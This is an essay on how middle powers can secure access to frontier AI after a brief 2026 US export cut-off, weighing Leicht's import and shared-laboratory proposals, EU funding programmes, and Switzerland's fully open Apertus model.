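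The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the US government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for tests. On 30 June it was still negotiating with the government over when its international Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. The government later also dropped the limits on GPT-5.6.

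### What foreign users lost and how their governments responded

Most foreign users lost little. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few firms can have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The Glasswing partners may have lost more. Anthropic said that the order affected only the two new models, which would have left Mythos Preview available. But *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes an end to all foreign access to Mythos. If this account is right, some power companies and hospitals abroad lost a tool for checking their own software ten days after Anthropic had offered it to them.

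European officials treated the order as a political problem more than a practical one. The European Commission said that it was assessing the effect on users and that controls should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). She used the episode to urge quick adoption of measures to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology. In Canada, Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026) reported shock across the technology industry.

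In Anthropic's account of how the dispute ended, the company worked out the solution with the US government and Amazon. The account mentions no foreign government, and the countries that had lost access waited for the result.

### Does the episode show that a country needs its own model?

The case for building a model at home is that the best AI models matter for a country's security and prosperity, and a foreign government can take them away. A home-built model, the argument goes, would be good enough to replace them and beyond a foreign government's reach, and nothing cheaper would give the same protection. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes the alternative as a choice between "dependency and weakness": a state that adopts American or Chinese systems exposes itself to data theft and restrictions on service, and one that does without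 them falls behind.

How much a country needs the very best model depends on the use. *Import Imperatives*, an April 2026 essay by the policy researcher Anton Leicht, gives three reasons to want it. Firms with weaker AI may lose to foreign rivals wherever margins are thin, much as financial traders lose money by being microseconds late. AI-written filings and legal challenges could overwhelm government offices if their own tools are worse. Attackers will have systems close to the frontier, by stealing them, bypassing safeguards or using open-weight models, so defenders need something at least as good.

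The last of these is the most convincing. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. A power company that gets such a model early can use those months to repair its software before attackers have the same tool, whereas a ministry that uses AI to translate letters loses little by waiting a year. Countries therefore do need the best model, but only for a fairly small part of what they do with AI.

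In June 2026, the US government showed that a government can cut off foreign access to its country's models. It needed only a letter to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, called the order a reversal by Washington. Buyers will find it hard to plan around a policy that can reverse overnight.

Sceptics reply that the ban was short and had domestic causes. Zafar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The research group Forethought says the government had threatened the company over its refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance. This looks much more like a dispute between a government and a company than a plan to pressure allies, and neither account mentions a demand on a foreign state.

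A country can sometimes avoid deliberate pressure by staying on good terms with Washington, but good relations don't protect it from a dispute in which it has no part. Nobody knew on 12 June that the ban would end after 19 days. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect restrictions to become more aggressive if AI progress speeds up, because security agencies will want to limit the spread of models with greater cyber and military abilities.

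The claim that foreign governments could not interfere with a home-built model is weaker, because most countries would train it on American chips. Leicht, who later argued for a jointly owned laboratory, expects Washington to resist any serious foreign attempt to reach the frontier. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* says Washington could block exports of Nvidia's chips, impose tariffs, share less intelligence, and restrict the AI coding agents that the foreign engineers would use.

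Still, losing chip supplies does harm more slowly than losing access to a model. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the day the order arrived. A country that can't buy more chips can keep running its trained model on the servers it already has. The model would fall further behind the frontier each month, but hospitals and ministries would have time to find an alternative.

It is even more doubtful that the model would be good enough. The Oxford Martin School thinks that mid-sized economies probably cannot develop frontier AI on their own. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow. The dependence argument therefore gives a single country some reason to keep a weaker model in reserve, but it doesn't show that the country could match the models it might lose. A frontier laboratory would cost so much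 that only a group of countries could plausibly pay for one.

### Cheaper ways to protect access

Forethought suggests three ways a country can protect its access to American models. It can host secure data centres for a frontier company in return for guaranteed access. It can use the company's models so widely that cutting the country off would be expensive. It can also buy shares in the company.

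None of these would have done much against the June order. Anthropic's licence requirement covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it, so a data centre in Toronto or Paris would not have kept the models available. Wide use didn't deter the government, whose order took a model away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count. Shareholders can vote on a company's directors but can't overrule the Commerce Department. Such deals are better protection against the company itself raising prices or serving other customers first. They could also strengthen the company's position when it argues with its own government, which is part of Forethought's case for hosting data centres.

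To guard against an order like the one in June, a country would need a promise from the US government itself, such as a licence agreed in advance for its hospitals, power companies and security services. The US would want something in return, and Chatham House warns that countries which align with a superpower may have to adopt its standards, regulations and values even where these conflict with their own preferences.

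A country with something the United States needs can bargain for better terms. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position at a chokepoint in the supply chain, a stage that few or no others can replace, is valuable in almost every future they can foresee. But a government's control over such a position is easy to overestimate. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in it, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give the government control.

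In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2026) objects that when every country tries to use its chokepoints, they all become less secure. For example, the Dutch company ASML needs mirrors from Zeiss in Germany for its chipmaking machines. If the Dutch government stopped exports to put pressure on Washington, it would also hurt Zeiss and the Taiwanese factories that make chips for everyone. Other countries would then try to do without Dutch machines, as South Korea did with Japanese chemicals, so the threat is most useful when a government never has to carry it out.

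### Leicht's case for importing

Leicht proposes that countries deal with their dependence by importing frontier AI under much better contracts. He thinks governments make two opposite mistakes. Some assume that good AI will always be easy to buy, and may end up begging for access in a crisis. Others see how important AI is and conclude that they must build their own, which he thinks will fail because the United States and China lead on every input, including the income from selling the models. By his account, even the most ambitious projects elsewhere would only reach the computing capacity America had a year earlier.

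Leicht is nearly as wary of national fast-followers such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere. If following costs a fixed share of what the leaders spend, but customers mostly pay for the best models, a follower's losses grow every year. These projects also fail slowly, because a minister who has put a couple of hundred million into one will be tempted to wait another year before admitting that it isn't working. Meanwhile, the government may push its own offices and firms to use the weaker product. Leicht's half-joking example is French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of every meeting struggling with domestic video software, then give up and phone each other.

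He also finds the ordinary ways of buying AI inadequate. Subscriptions and pay-per-use access let young companies set the terms, and these companies often change their prices and products. He also doubts the supply of good open-weight models will last. He wants governments to negotiate national framework agreements that cover their own use and guarantee conditions for private firms. The closest example he finds is a technology deal between Britain and the United States, which had stalled by the time he wrote. He says the agreements should deal separately with three risks.

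| Risk | What the supplier does | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | Raises prices or withholds the full version of a model | Data-centre contracts and software that let the buyer switch models |
| Rationing | Moves scarce computing power to other customers or to training | Suppliers in several countries, and some computing at home |
| Cut-off | Ends access altogether | Secure national data centres for security uses, and a fast-follower in an allied country |

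Countries cannot fully protect themselves against rationing, because they cannot stockpile AI as they do oil. Leicht also does not think a country should prepare its whole economy for a cut-off, since doing so in peacetime would be ruinously expensive. He called a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporting country's credibility for a long time.

Two months later the United States did cut off access, briefly and apparently without meaning to pressure any importer. Leicht's reasoning about deliberate pressure may still be sound, but he underrated the chance that a government would cut off access for other reasons. The order also exposed a weakness in one of his remedies, because a secure data centre in Germany running Mythos 5 under contract would still have needed an American licence. The allied fast-follower would have kept working, and Leicht suggests that European countries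 might keep Mistral in business for this purpose. He and the supporters of sovereign AI therefore disagree less about whether to have such a developer than about how much to spend on it and whether to make anyone use it. He would give it limited support and no protection from foreign competition.

### Four possible futures

How well importing works depends on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, base their advice on the speed of progress at the frontier and on the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. These two variables produce four scenarios, named Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. The variables can influence each other, since training with enormous amounts of compute may both speed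 up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The world may also move from one scenario to another.

In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and the gap between the leading companies and the rest is large. A few companies build systems that others can't copy, partly because they have learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has both the ability and a reason to restrict its best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best option for some middle powers may be a place in the supply chain, or some other form of mutual dependence, that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

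The same two variables can guide a country in each of the four cases. The Netherlands has a chokepoint in ASML. Canada has good researchers, plentiful electricity and Cohere, but no equivalent of ASML, so their most sensible strategies would differ.

| Speed of progress | Gap | Netherlands | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Offer reliable supply of ASML's machines in return for guaranteed access | Offer electricity and data-centre sites, and bargain jointly with countries that have chokepoints |
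| Slow | Large | Negotiate long access agreements and help to pay for a shared model | Buy access now and put more effort into a shared model |
| Fast | Small | Adopt cheap models quickly and strengthen cyber-defence | Do the same, and secure enough compute to run them |
| Slow | Small | Adapt models to local industry and protect ASML's technical lead | Adapt models to local industry and buy from whoever is cheapest |

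If progress is fast and the gap is large, the Netherlands is in a stronger position than Canada. However, a Dutch export ban would take months or years to hurt American AI companies, because chip factories can keep running the machines they already own, while the American government could cut off Dutch users in an afternoon. The Dutch government would do best to get its guarantee in writing before any dispute begins. Canada has less to offer, because American companies can find electricity and land elsewhere, and it has the most to gain from bargaining as part of a group. A purely Canadian model would do little for Canada or for either country's rivals or allies, because it would fall further behind every month.

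The case for building is strongest when progress is slow and the gap to the leading models is large, because those models are worth having and improve slowly enough for a determined follower to catch up. Canada has more reason than the Netherlands to try, since it can't rely on a chokepoint to keep its access open. But if the gap comes from a shortage of chips or a well-kept secret, slow progress alone won't close it.

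When the gap is small, a cut-off like the one in June does limited damage because users can switch to something nearly as good. ASML still earns a lot of money for the Netherlands, but the Dutch government no longer needs it to secure access to models. If progress is also fast, the danger comes from the speed of change. Criminals get powerful models at about the same time as hospitals, and firms that adapt late lose business. If progress is slow, both countries have time to experiment. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball say that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

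At the end of 2026, progress was fast and the best open-weight model was only about three months behind, a small gap for most uses. The gap could widen if American companies learn to prevent distillation, export controls hold Chinese developers back, or those developers stop publishing their best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and prepare for the most dangerous outcomes, but warn against waiting for certainty. Taiwan's investment in chips in the early 1980s paid off decades later. If the gap widened, Canada would need to act sooner than the Netherlands, because the Dutch already have ASML and Canada would need years to build anything that gave it similar influence.

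## The proposal for a jointly owned frontier laboratory

In *The Moonshot*, published within days of the June cut-off, Leicht (2026) estimates that a coalition of democracies would need to spend about $500 billion over four years on a shared frontier laboratory to match the best American ones. He still prefers the approach he argued for in April, importing AI under better contracts. He thinks the laboratory makes sense only if frontier models bring decisive economic and military power and allies cannot rely on Washington to supply the models. He sees growing evidence for both conditions but treats neither as certain.

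Leicht expects some readers to take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea is absurd. He doubts that the laboratory will be built, because cautious governments would have to stake their finances on a technology they still consider speculative. He expects them to keep managing their dependence through access deals and American investment.

### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht offers his figures as orders of magnitude and warns that those for chips and data centres could be off by a lot.

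| Item | Cost over four years (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Compensation to keep voters and industry on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy (3 for running costs, 10 for grids and power plants) | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The items add up to roughly $500 billion, or $125 billion a year, which is about a sixth of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. Leicht thinks this comparison is misleading, because those companies need computing for billions of users and the laboratory would have few users at first. He starts instead from the computing that one major American laboratory has already scheduled, which he puts at about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. The cost works out at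 $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the data centre around it.

The training costs of only a few million dollars that some Chinese developers have reported cover just the final training run. A laboratory also needs computing for experiments, for further training after the main run, and for the AI agents that write much of its code. Until its own data centres opened, it would rent what computing it could and take over government supercomputers from the scientists who now use them. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster, so the $25 billion for this interim computing would cover that one contract for 20 months.

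The staff figure contains a small error. Leicht allows $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for a technical staff of 3,000, and at least $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving their current employers. But at the $5–8 million a year he proposes for each senior researcher, all 150 would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years. The energy figure looks low. Data centres drawing 5 gigawatts use 43.8 million megawatt-hours a year, so if electricity cost $68 per megawatt-hour, $3 billion would pay for only one year at full load. Neither correction changes the total by more than a few percent.

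The $80 billion for political compensation is larger than the wage bill. It would fund electricity subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, and direct payments to people who lose out as the project advances. Leicht calls it "a package of bribes", though he notes that some governments were already considering such spending.

The $500 billion budget for reaching the frontier also covers only four years, and staying there would cost more. If all went well, the laboratory might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch, but Leicht thinks the model would stay competitive for only about three months. American companies fund each new model with income from a huge market, whereas the coalition's laboratory would at first sell to governments and high-security users. Leicht expects it to need subsidies for the foreseeable future. Members might also have to push their own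 firms to use its models.

### The coalition and its commitments

Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely founders. Europe has the most money and industry, Canada has researchers, and both Canada and Australia have good sites for data centres. Britain, Japan and South Korea would strengthen the group, but he doubts they could be relied on to join, because they need American security guarantees. The US government could also draw members away one at a time. For example, a British government might find it hard to refuse an offer of large American data centres and an exemption from export controls.

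To discourage members from leaving, the proposal would have them hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure early and irrevocably. Each would own part of the company and lose its stake if it left too soon. The model is Airbus, in which governments carried the early risk and owned part of the result. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access at a tier below membership, without full voting rights.

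The company would be structured like an American AI developer, with a small group of founders in charge. It would buy roughly half of the coalition's existing AI sector, including teams from Mistral, Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Leicht would not build on those companies' structures or brands, because he thinks the best researchers see them as failures.

Europe has enough money for this. Brookings reports that EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, or 13.6% of the EU's GDP. On those figures, covering the full $125 billion a year without Canada or Australia would take about 0.7% of GDP. Agreeing to borrow it together would be much harder. Every member state must consent to the EU's long-term budget, new sources of revenue also need national ratification, and opponents would probably challenge a new round of common debt in court. Repayment of the EU's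 pandemic-era borrowing also begins in 2028, in the middle of the laboratory's four years.

### Keeping the chips coming

The laboratory would depend on Nvidia chips, and Washington could block their sale. Leicht hopes that Nvidia would lobby for the sale, because it wants many buyers and has much more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. He backs this up with a threat he calls the coercion shield. The coalition would ask only that the United States keep selling chips. If it stopped, the coalition would withhold ASML's lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory chips. This would hurt Nvidia directly, giving it another reason to lobby for the coalition.

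The shield is weakest for the coalition Leicht thinks most likely, which excludes Japan and South Korea. It would depend mainly on ASML, and a ban on the company's machines would take effect slowly. Leicht also admits that the threat would use up bargaining power these countries could otherwise use to gain access to American models. Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure at all, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It recommends stockpiling chips, buying from several suppliers and writing software that can move between their chips.

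American companies could also refuse to supply the coding agents that the laboratory's engineers would need at the start. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models. Leicht proposes paying a hefty premium for agents, $3 billion over 18 months, until the laboratory could use its own. He is just as worried about losing access to people. Researchers who change employers carry techniques with them, and he describes hiring them as "somewhat legal industrial espionage". As American laboratories become more secretive internally, each recruit will know less.

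### Are fast-followers useless?

A coalition that found $500 billion too much might fund a fast-follower instead, but Leicht thinks this would be useless for the purpose. If the United States withholds its best models and those models decide economic and military contests, a follower would be no substitute. It would also fall further behind, because it could not train on the leading models' answers or see what they can do, while the leaders would be using private coding agents to speed up their research. If the United States keeps selling access, he argues, a country would do better to import the best models and spend its money on using them well.

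The best reply is that most plausible futures lie between these two. The June cut-off, for instance, was brief and left older models available. A hospital or ministry could get through a longer interruption with a model several months old, even if it would never choose it in normal times. Leicht still wants governments to encourage fast-followers through ordinary economic policy, and he grants that they slightly weaken American developers' bargaining power. Fast-followers also let a firm adapt a model to confidential data without showing the data to a foreign supplier.

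The strength of the reply depends on how often a user needs the very best model. Brookings argues that in a grid, a railway or a hospital, the value comes more from operating data, reliability and legal control than from the raw quality of the model. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) goes further in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacking a later essay by Leicht and ridiculing the belief that frontier models are at the core of all value.

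Leicht's argument remains strong for cyber-defence and military intelligence. For most other uses, a slightly older model is a reasonable fallback, but each country doesn't need to train its own while good open-weight models are free. A domestic or allied developer protects against Chinese companies no longer publishing their models, and it can supply systems where regulators won't accept Chinese software. These benefits justify a modest programme costing far less than $500 billion.

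### Other ways to pool

Supporters of a shared laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so governments built them together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts the comparison on cost but not on security. CERN's research has little military use, so rival states can share it, whereas a frontier model is a strategic asset that a partner could steal. Belfield therefore rules out a joint project with China and prefers to follow the example of the F-35 fighter programme. The United States led that programme, its allies shared the cost, and larger contributors got more technology and earlier deliveries. However, the F-35 notoriously ran late and over budget, and a laboratory a year behind schedule would no longer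 be at the frontier.

Belfield proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and the main Western AI companies, and compares it with a purely private project and a purely national one. Belfield ranks the partnership first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a hostile race, second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgements supported by brief reasons. Belfield calls an allied laboratory without the United States "very much a second-best alternative", partly because East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

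The Brookings plan, which concentrates on industrial AI for critical services, would pool less than a jointly owned laboratory. Countries and companies that contribute money, data, energy or guaranteed purchases would get matching rights to the results. The guaranteed purchases matter most, since a developer can borrow against a signed contract. Airbus had launch customers, a balance sheet and responsibility for delivering aircraft, whereas Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a shared cloud, had a standards association and little capital. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

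The first joint project would grow out of Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. Noetra plans a model for real-world robotics around the 2030 financial year. Its partners would still depend on American suppliers, since its planned cluster uses about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

### What governments had funded by December 2026

No government had funded Leicht's laboratory. The closest project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. The Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes EFAI as pooling public computing and private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private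 sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, about 0.25% of Leicht's budget, and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in early 2026. In June, Leicht had already cited that plan as a good idea that the Commission had watered down. According to an automated news summary, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), EFAI will study new designs, such as models of the physical world, and will have 100 million GPU-hours a year. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. This could support serious research, but Leicht thinks pursuing new designs is unlikely to succeed because a richer American laboratory would probably find a better one first.

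Other European money is going into models, computing and industrial projects.

| Programme | Resources | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EUROPA, an open model in all 24 official EU languages | Up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year | Commission chose the developers in June 2026 |
| LUMI-AI, a supercomputer in Finland | €388 million | Ordered by August 2026 |
| AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money | Tender opened in July 2026; first sites expected around mid-2028 |
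| Industrial AI projects of 19 EU countries | Over €10 billion | Planned |

The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) promises performance at the forefront of global AI from a model with more than 400 billion parameters, built by a group led by the Italian company Domyn. Size alone won't achieve that, and the computing allocation lasts only a year, according to the grants site Granted AI. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, and six countries are paying for LUMI-AI, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. The Good Lobby counts 77 early proposals for gigafactories at 60 sites, and competition among hosts could spread the gigafactories thinly. Krempl (2026) reported the 19-country plan in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*. At the Paris summit where EFAI began, 80 companies also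 presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

Canada and Germany have agreed to cooperate on AI but have not announced a joint laboratory. Their ministers signed a declaration of intent in February 2026 and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to expand computing, research and training. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) gives no funding figure. The two governments had agreed on a joint call for proposals in December 2025, but for quantum technology (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies*, 2025). Finland may join the alliance, according to the AI Governance Tracker.

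### Safety duties and the power to stop a training run

Leicht says very little about safety, with no line for it in his budget and no tests that a model must pass before release. Each member government would appoint a senior official, whom he calls a czar, with a team modelled on the British taskforce that became the first AI safety institute. The czars would warn the laboratory when it came up against a government's firmest requirements, and warn governments when they were getting in the laboratory's way. They would have no part in technical operations, so the founders would decide whether to continue a dangerous training run unless governments cut off the money or the electricity. The rules against leaving would make even that difficult. If Canada alone judged a run too dangerous and pulled out, it would lose its stake while the run continued in another country.

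Belfield would give governments more control. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier training run before starting it, and they might eventually need regulators' approval. In a related proposal for an agreement on chips, Belfield describes hardware that would start a large run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Any party could then block a run, but chipmakers would first have to develop the hardware and build it into their products.

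Brookings, by contrast, opposes single-country vetoes. It would require a supermajority to approve major allocations, so that no single member can block them, and would leave technical decisions to professionals. A worried government could deny computing to a training run only if enough other members joined it. The proposal includes shared testing, mainly to make industrial systems reliable, and sets no limit on dangerous capabilities.

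The original European plan promised models that would be more capable, more reliable and closer to European values. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in *Frontier AI initiative* that researchers should understand how the models work and users should be able to control them. It also wants strong protection against theft and a board that doesn't need unanimity, which could halt or continue a run despite one member's objection. Non-profit status would relieve the laboratory of commercial pressure to release models early, but that protection might not last, because the plan was to hand successful projects to private investors. According to the AI Governance Tracker, Canada and Germany list AI safety and frontier AI as possible areas of cooperation, and name LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit for AI that is safe by design, as a possible partner.

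Belfield's partnership is the only one of these designs that would merge developers already at the frontier. It would bring American companies into one project and later add those that remained, although China would still compete. Leicht's laboratory would absorb Mistral and Cohere, but neither is at the frontier, so if it succeeded, it would add a competitor there. A leader is under more pressure to cut precautions when a rival is close behind, and Leicht's laboratory would have to get close to be worth building. Friendly owners might ease that pressure, but perhaps not if they were threatening to withhold ASML's machines. EFAI and the Brookings plan add little pressure because neither has the computing power to approach the leaders.

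## Switzerland: a fully open public model

In September 2025 the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus, a language model developed by two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, and the public Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Apertus is fully open, meaning that the release includes the training code and the recipes for assembling the training data as well as the trained parameters. Anyone can download and inspect the model and, with enough computing power, rebuild it. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that supports the initiative, quotes Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, calling Apertus a "blueprint" for trustworthy and sovereign AI.

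When CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5, Jaggi's colleague Imanol Schlag said Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The project is therefore a test of what a small, rich country can do if it puts lawful data and openness ahead of capability.

### Size and cost

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus*, the technical report on the first version (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. The language count describes the training data more than the models' skills. The later training that teaches a model to hold a conversation covered 149 languages, and the team tested the models in 94.

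The training ran on Alps, a CSCS supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia chips. The larger model used up to 4,096 of them and took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues count around 6 million chip-hours for the main run, excluding failures and slow starts. They estimate that a well-prepared team could repeat the run in 90 days on 4,096 chips, using 8.8 million chip-hours and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

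CSCS granted the computing time, so the builders did not have to rent it commercially. Renting the chips for 90 days at an assumed $2–3 per chip-hour would have cost $18–27 million, excluding salaries, experiments and the smaller model. Even $27 million is less than 0.01% of the budget for Leicht's proposed frontier laboratory.

### Removing data that owners had withdrawn

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, should not copy. Developers who respect these files usually follow only the version in place on the day of the crawl. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2019 may still be in the archives that developers train on.

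The Swiss team applied websites' refusals of AI crawlers retroactively. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large public collections and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. It then checked the January 2025 version of each site's robots.txt file for rules against AI crawlers and deleted the content those rules covered from all the material collected between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

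The procedure still requires the owner to object. The team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission, even if the site had gone offline, and did not check sites outside the top two million. An article that its publisher had blocked could also stay in the data if another site had copied it.

To remove personal data, the team searched the text for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced them with neutral markers. Software can find these identifiers in hundreds of terabytes of text because they have a recognisable format. The search would miss names and medical histories, which have no such format. The team also skipped mathematics and computer code, where the search produced too many false alarms.

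Licences mattered most when the team fine-tuned the model on examples of questions and good answers. It dropped collections whose licences forbade commercial use, required users to share their own work on the same terms, or were unclear. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning an unfinished version of the 8-billion-parameter model with and without this filter. With the filter, the average over 13 English measures fell from 46.6% to 43.5%, and over six multilingual ones from 47.4% to 45.6%. These averages are recalculated from the paper's table, because those in its text don't match it.

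Nearly all the loss in English came from one test of general knowledge, MMLU, which the team scored in two ways. The score fell from 53.8% to 39.1% by one method and from 51.3% to 25.3% by the stricter one. The average of the other 11 measures did not change. Clean licences may therefore have reduced the model's ability less than the overall figure indicates, particularly if the strict method penalised answers for their format.

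### Training the model not to recite

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and they may learn to repeat a passage word for word if it appears many times in their training data. This can infringe copyright or expose private information. The Swiss team used a method called Goldfish loss, in which the model reads every token but is not trained to predict about 2% of them. A formula based on the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones are excluded, so the same tokens are excluded each time a passage repeats.

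A 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If the model predicted each missing token correctly half the time, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

The team tested the method by planting passages from old books in the training data, each between one and 128 times. It then gave the finished model the start of a passage and compared the continuation with the original. The overlap was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, no higher than for books the team had not planted. The team reports no loss of performance from leaving out 2% of the tokens.

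The method fails when the web contains slightly different copies of the same text. An extra line break changes the result of the formula, so the gaps fall in different places and the model can learn the whole passage by combining the copies. Of 10,672 test passages, the model reproduced 22 almost completely, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Reproducing those works is harmless, but the method would also fail to protect a news agency's report that hundreds of sites republish with small changes.

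### Values that outsiders can read

Every developer decides how its model should answer questions about politics, religion or morals, but few publish the full basis for their decisions. The Swiss team wrote an 11-article charter covering matters such as preventing harm, respecting privacy and keeping humans in control. The team used an existing scoring model to rank answers to ordinary questions. For about 73,000 controversial prompts, it used another AI model to grade each answer from 1 to 9 against the charter, then trained Apertus to favour answers with higher grades.

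The team also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article, and used the answers of the 88% who passed an attention check. Of the non-neutral answers, 97.3% were favourable. This is weak evidence that the charter captures specifically Swiss values, because hardly anyone objects to clear answers or preventing harm, and respondents didn't have to give anything up.

The Swiss team wrote the rules for grading answers but relied on Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to apply them. Many of the sample answers came from Qwen models or from Meta's Llama. Because the team published all this, outsiders can see which models it relied on and replace the grader.

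Outside reviewers give the documentation mixed marks. The OSAI Index, which compares how open AI models are, calls the first version's data sheets well documented and links to that version's lists of blocked sites. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the newer version's short public summary of training data a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, mainly because the developers said they had used crawlers but gave no details. Specialists can examine the underlying lists, but a photographer who wants to know whether a crawler took her pictures needs the summary.

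The project has also changed how it describes its legal position. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative headed its home page "Compliant at Scale" and said the model was built to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. By November it had changed the heading to "Responsible at Scale" and removed the sentence about the Act. For Swiss law, Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite an assessment by two lawyers who also advised the project.

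### How good is it?

The first version did well against other fully open models and badly against the best open-weight models of similar size. These are some of the 2025 scores, in percent, for the larger Apertus model, OLMo 2 (a fully open American model), Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
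| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Coding (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Following instructions in several languages | 74.7 | 80.6 | 88.7 | 83.8 |

Llama outperformed Apertus, the Swiss model, on knowledge of Switzerland, but Apertus was better at translating between German and all six written forms of Romansh. Large companies have little commercial reason to serve Romansh, a national language with about 60,000 speakers.

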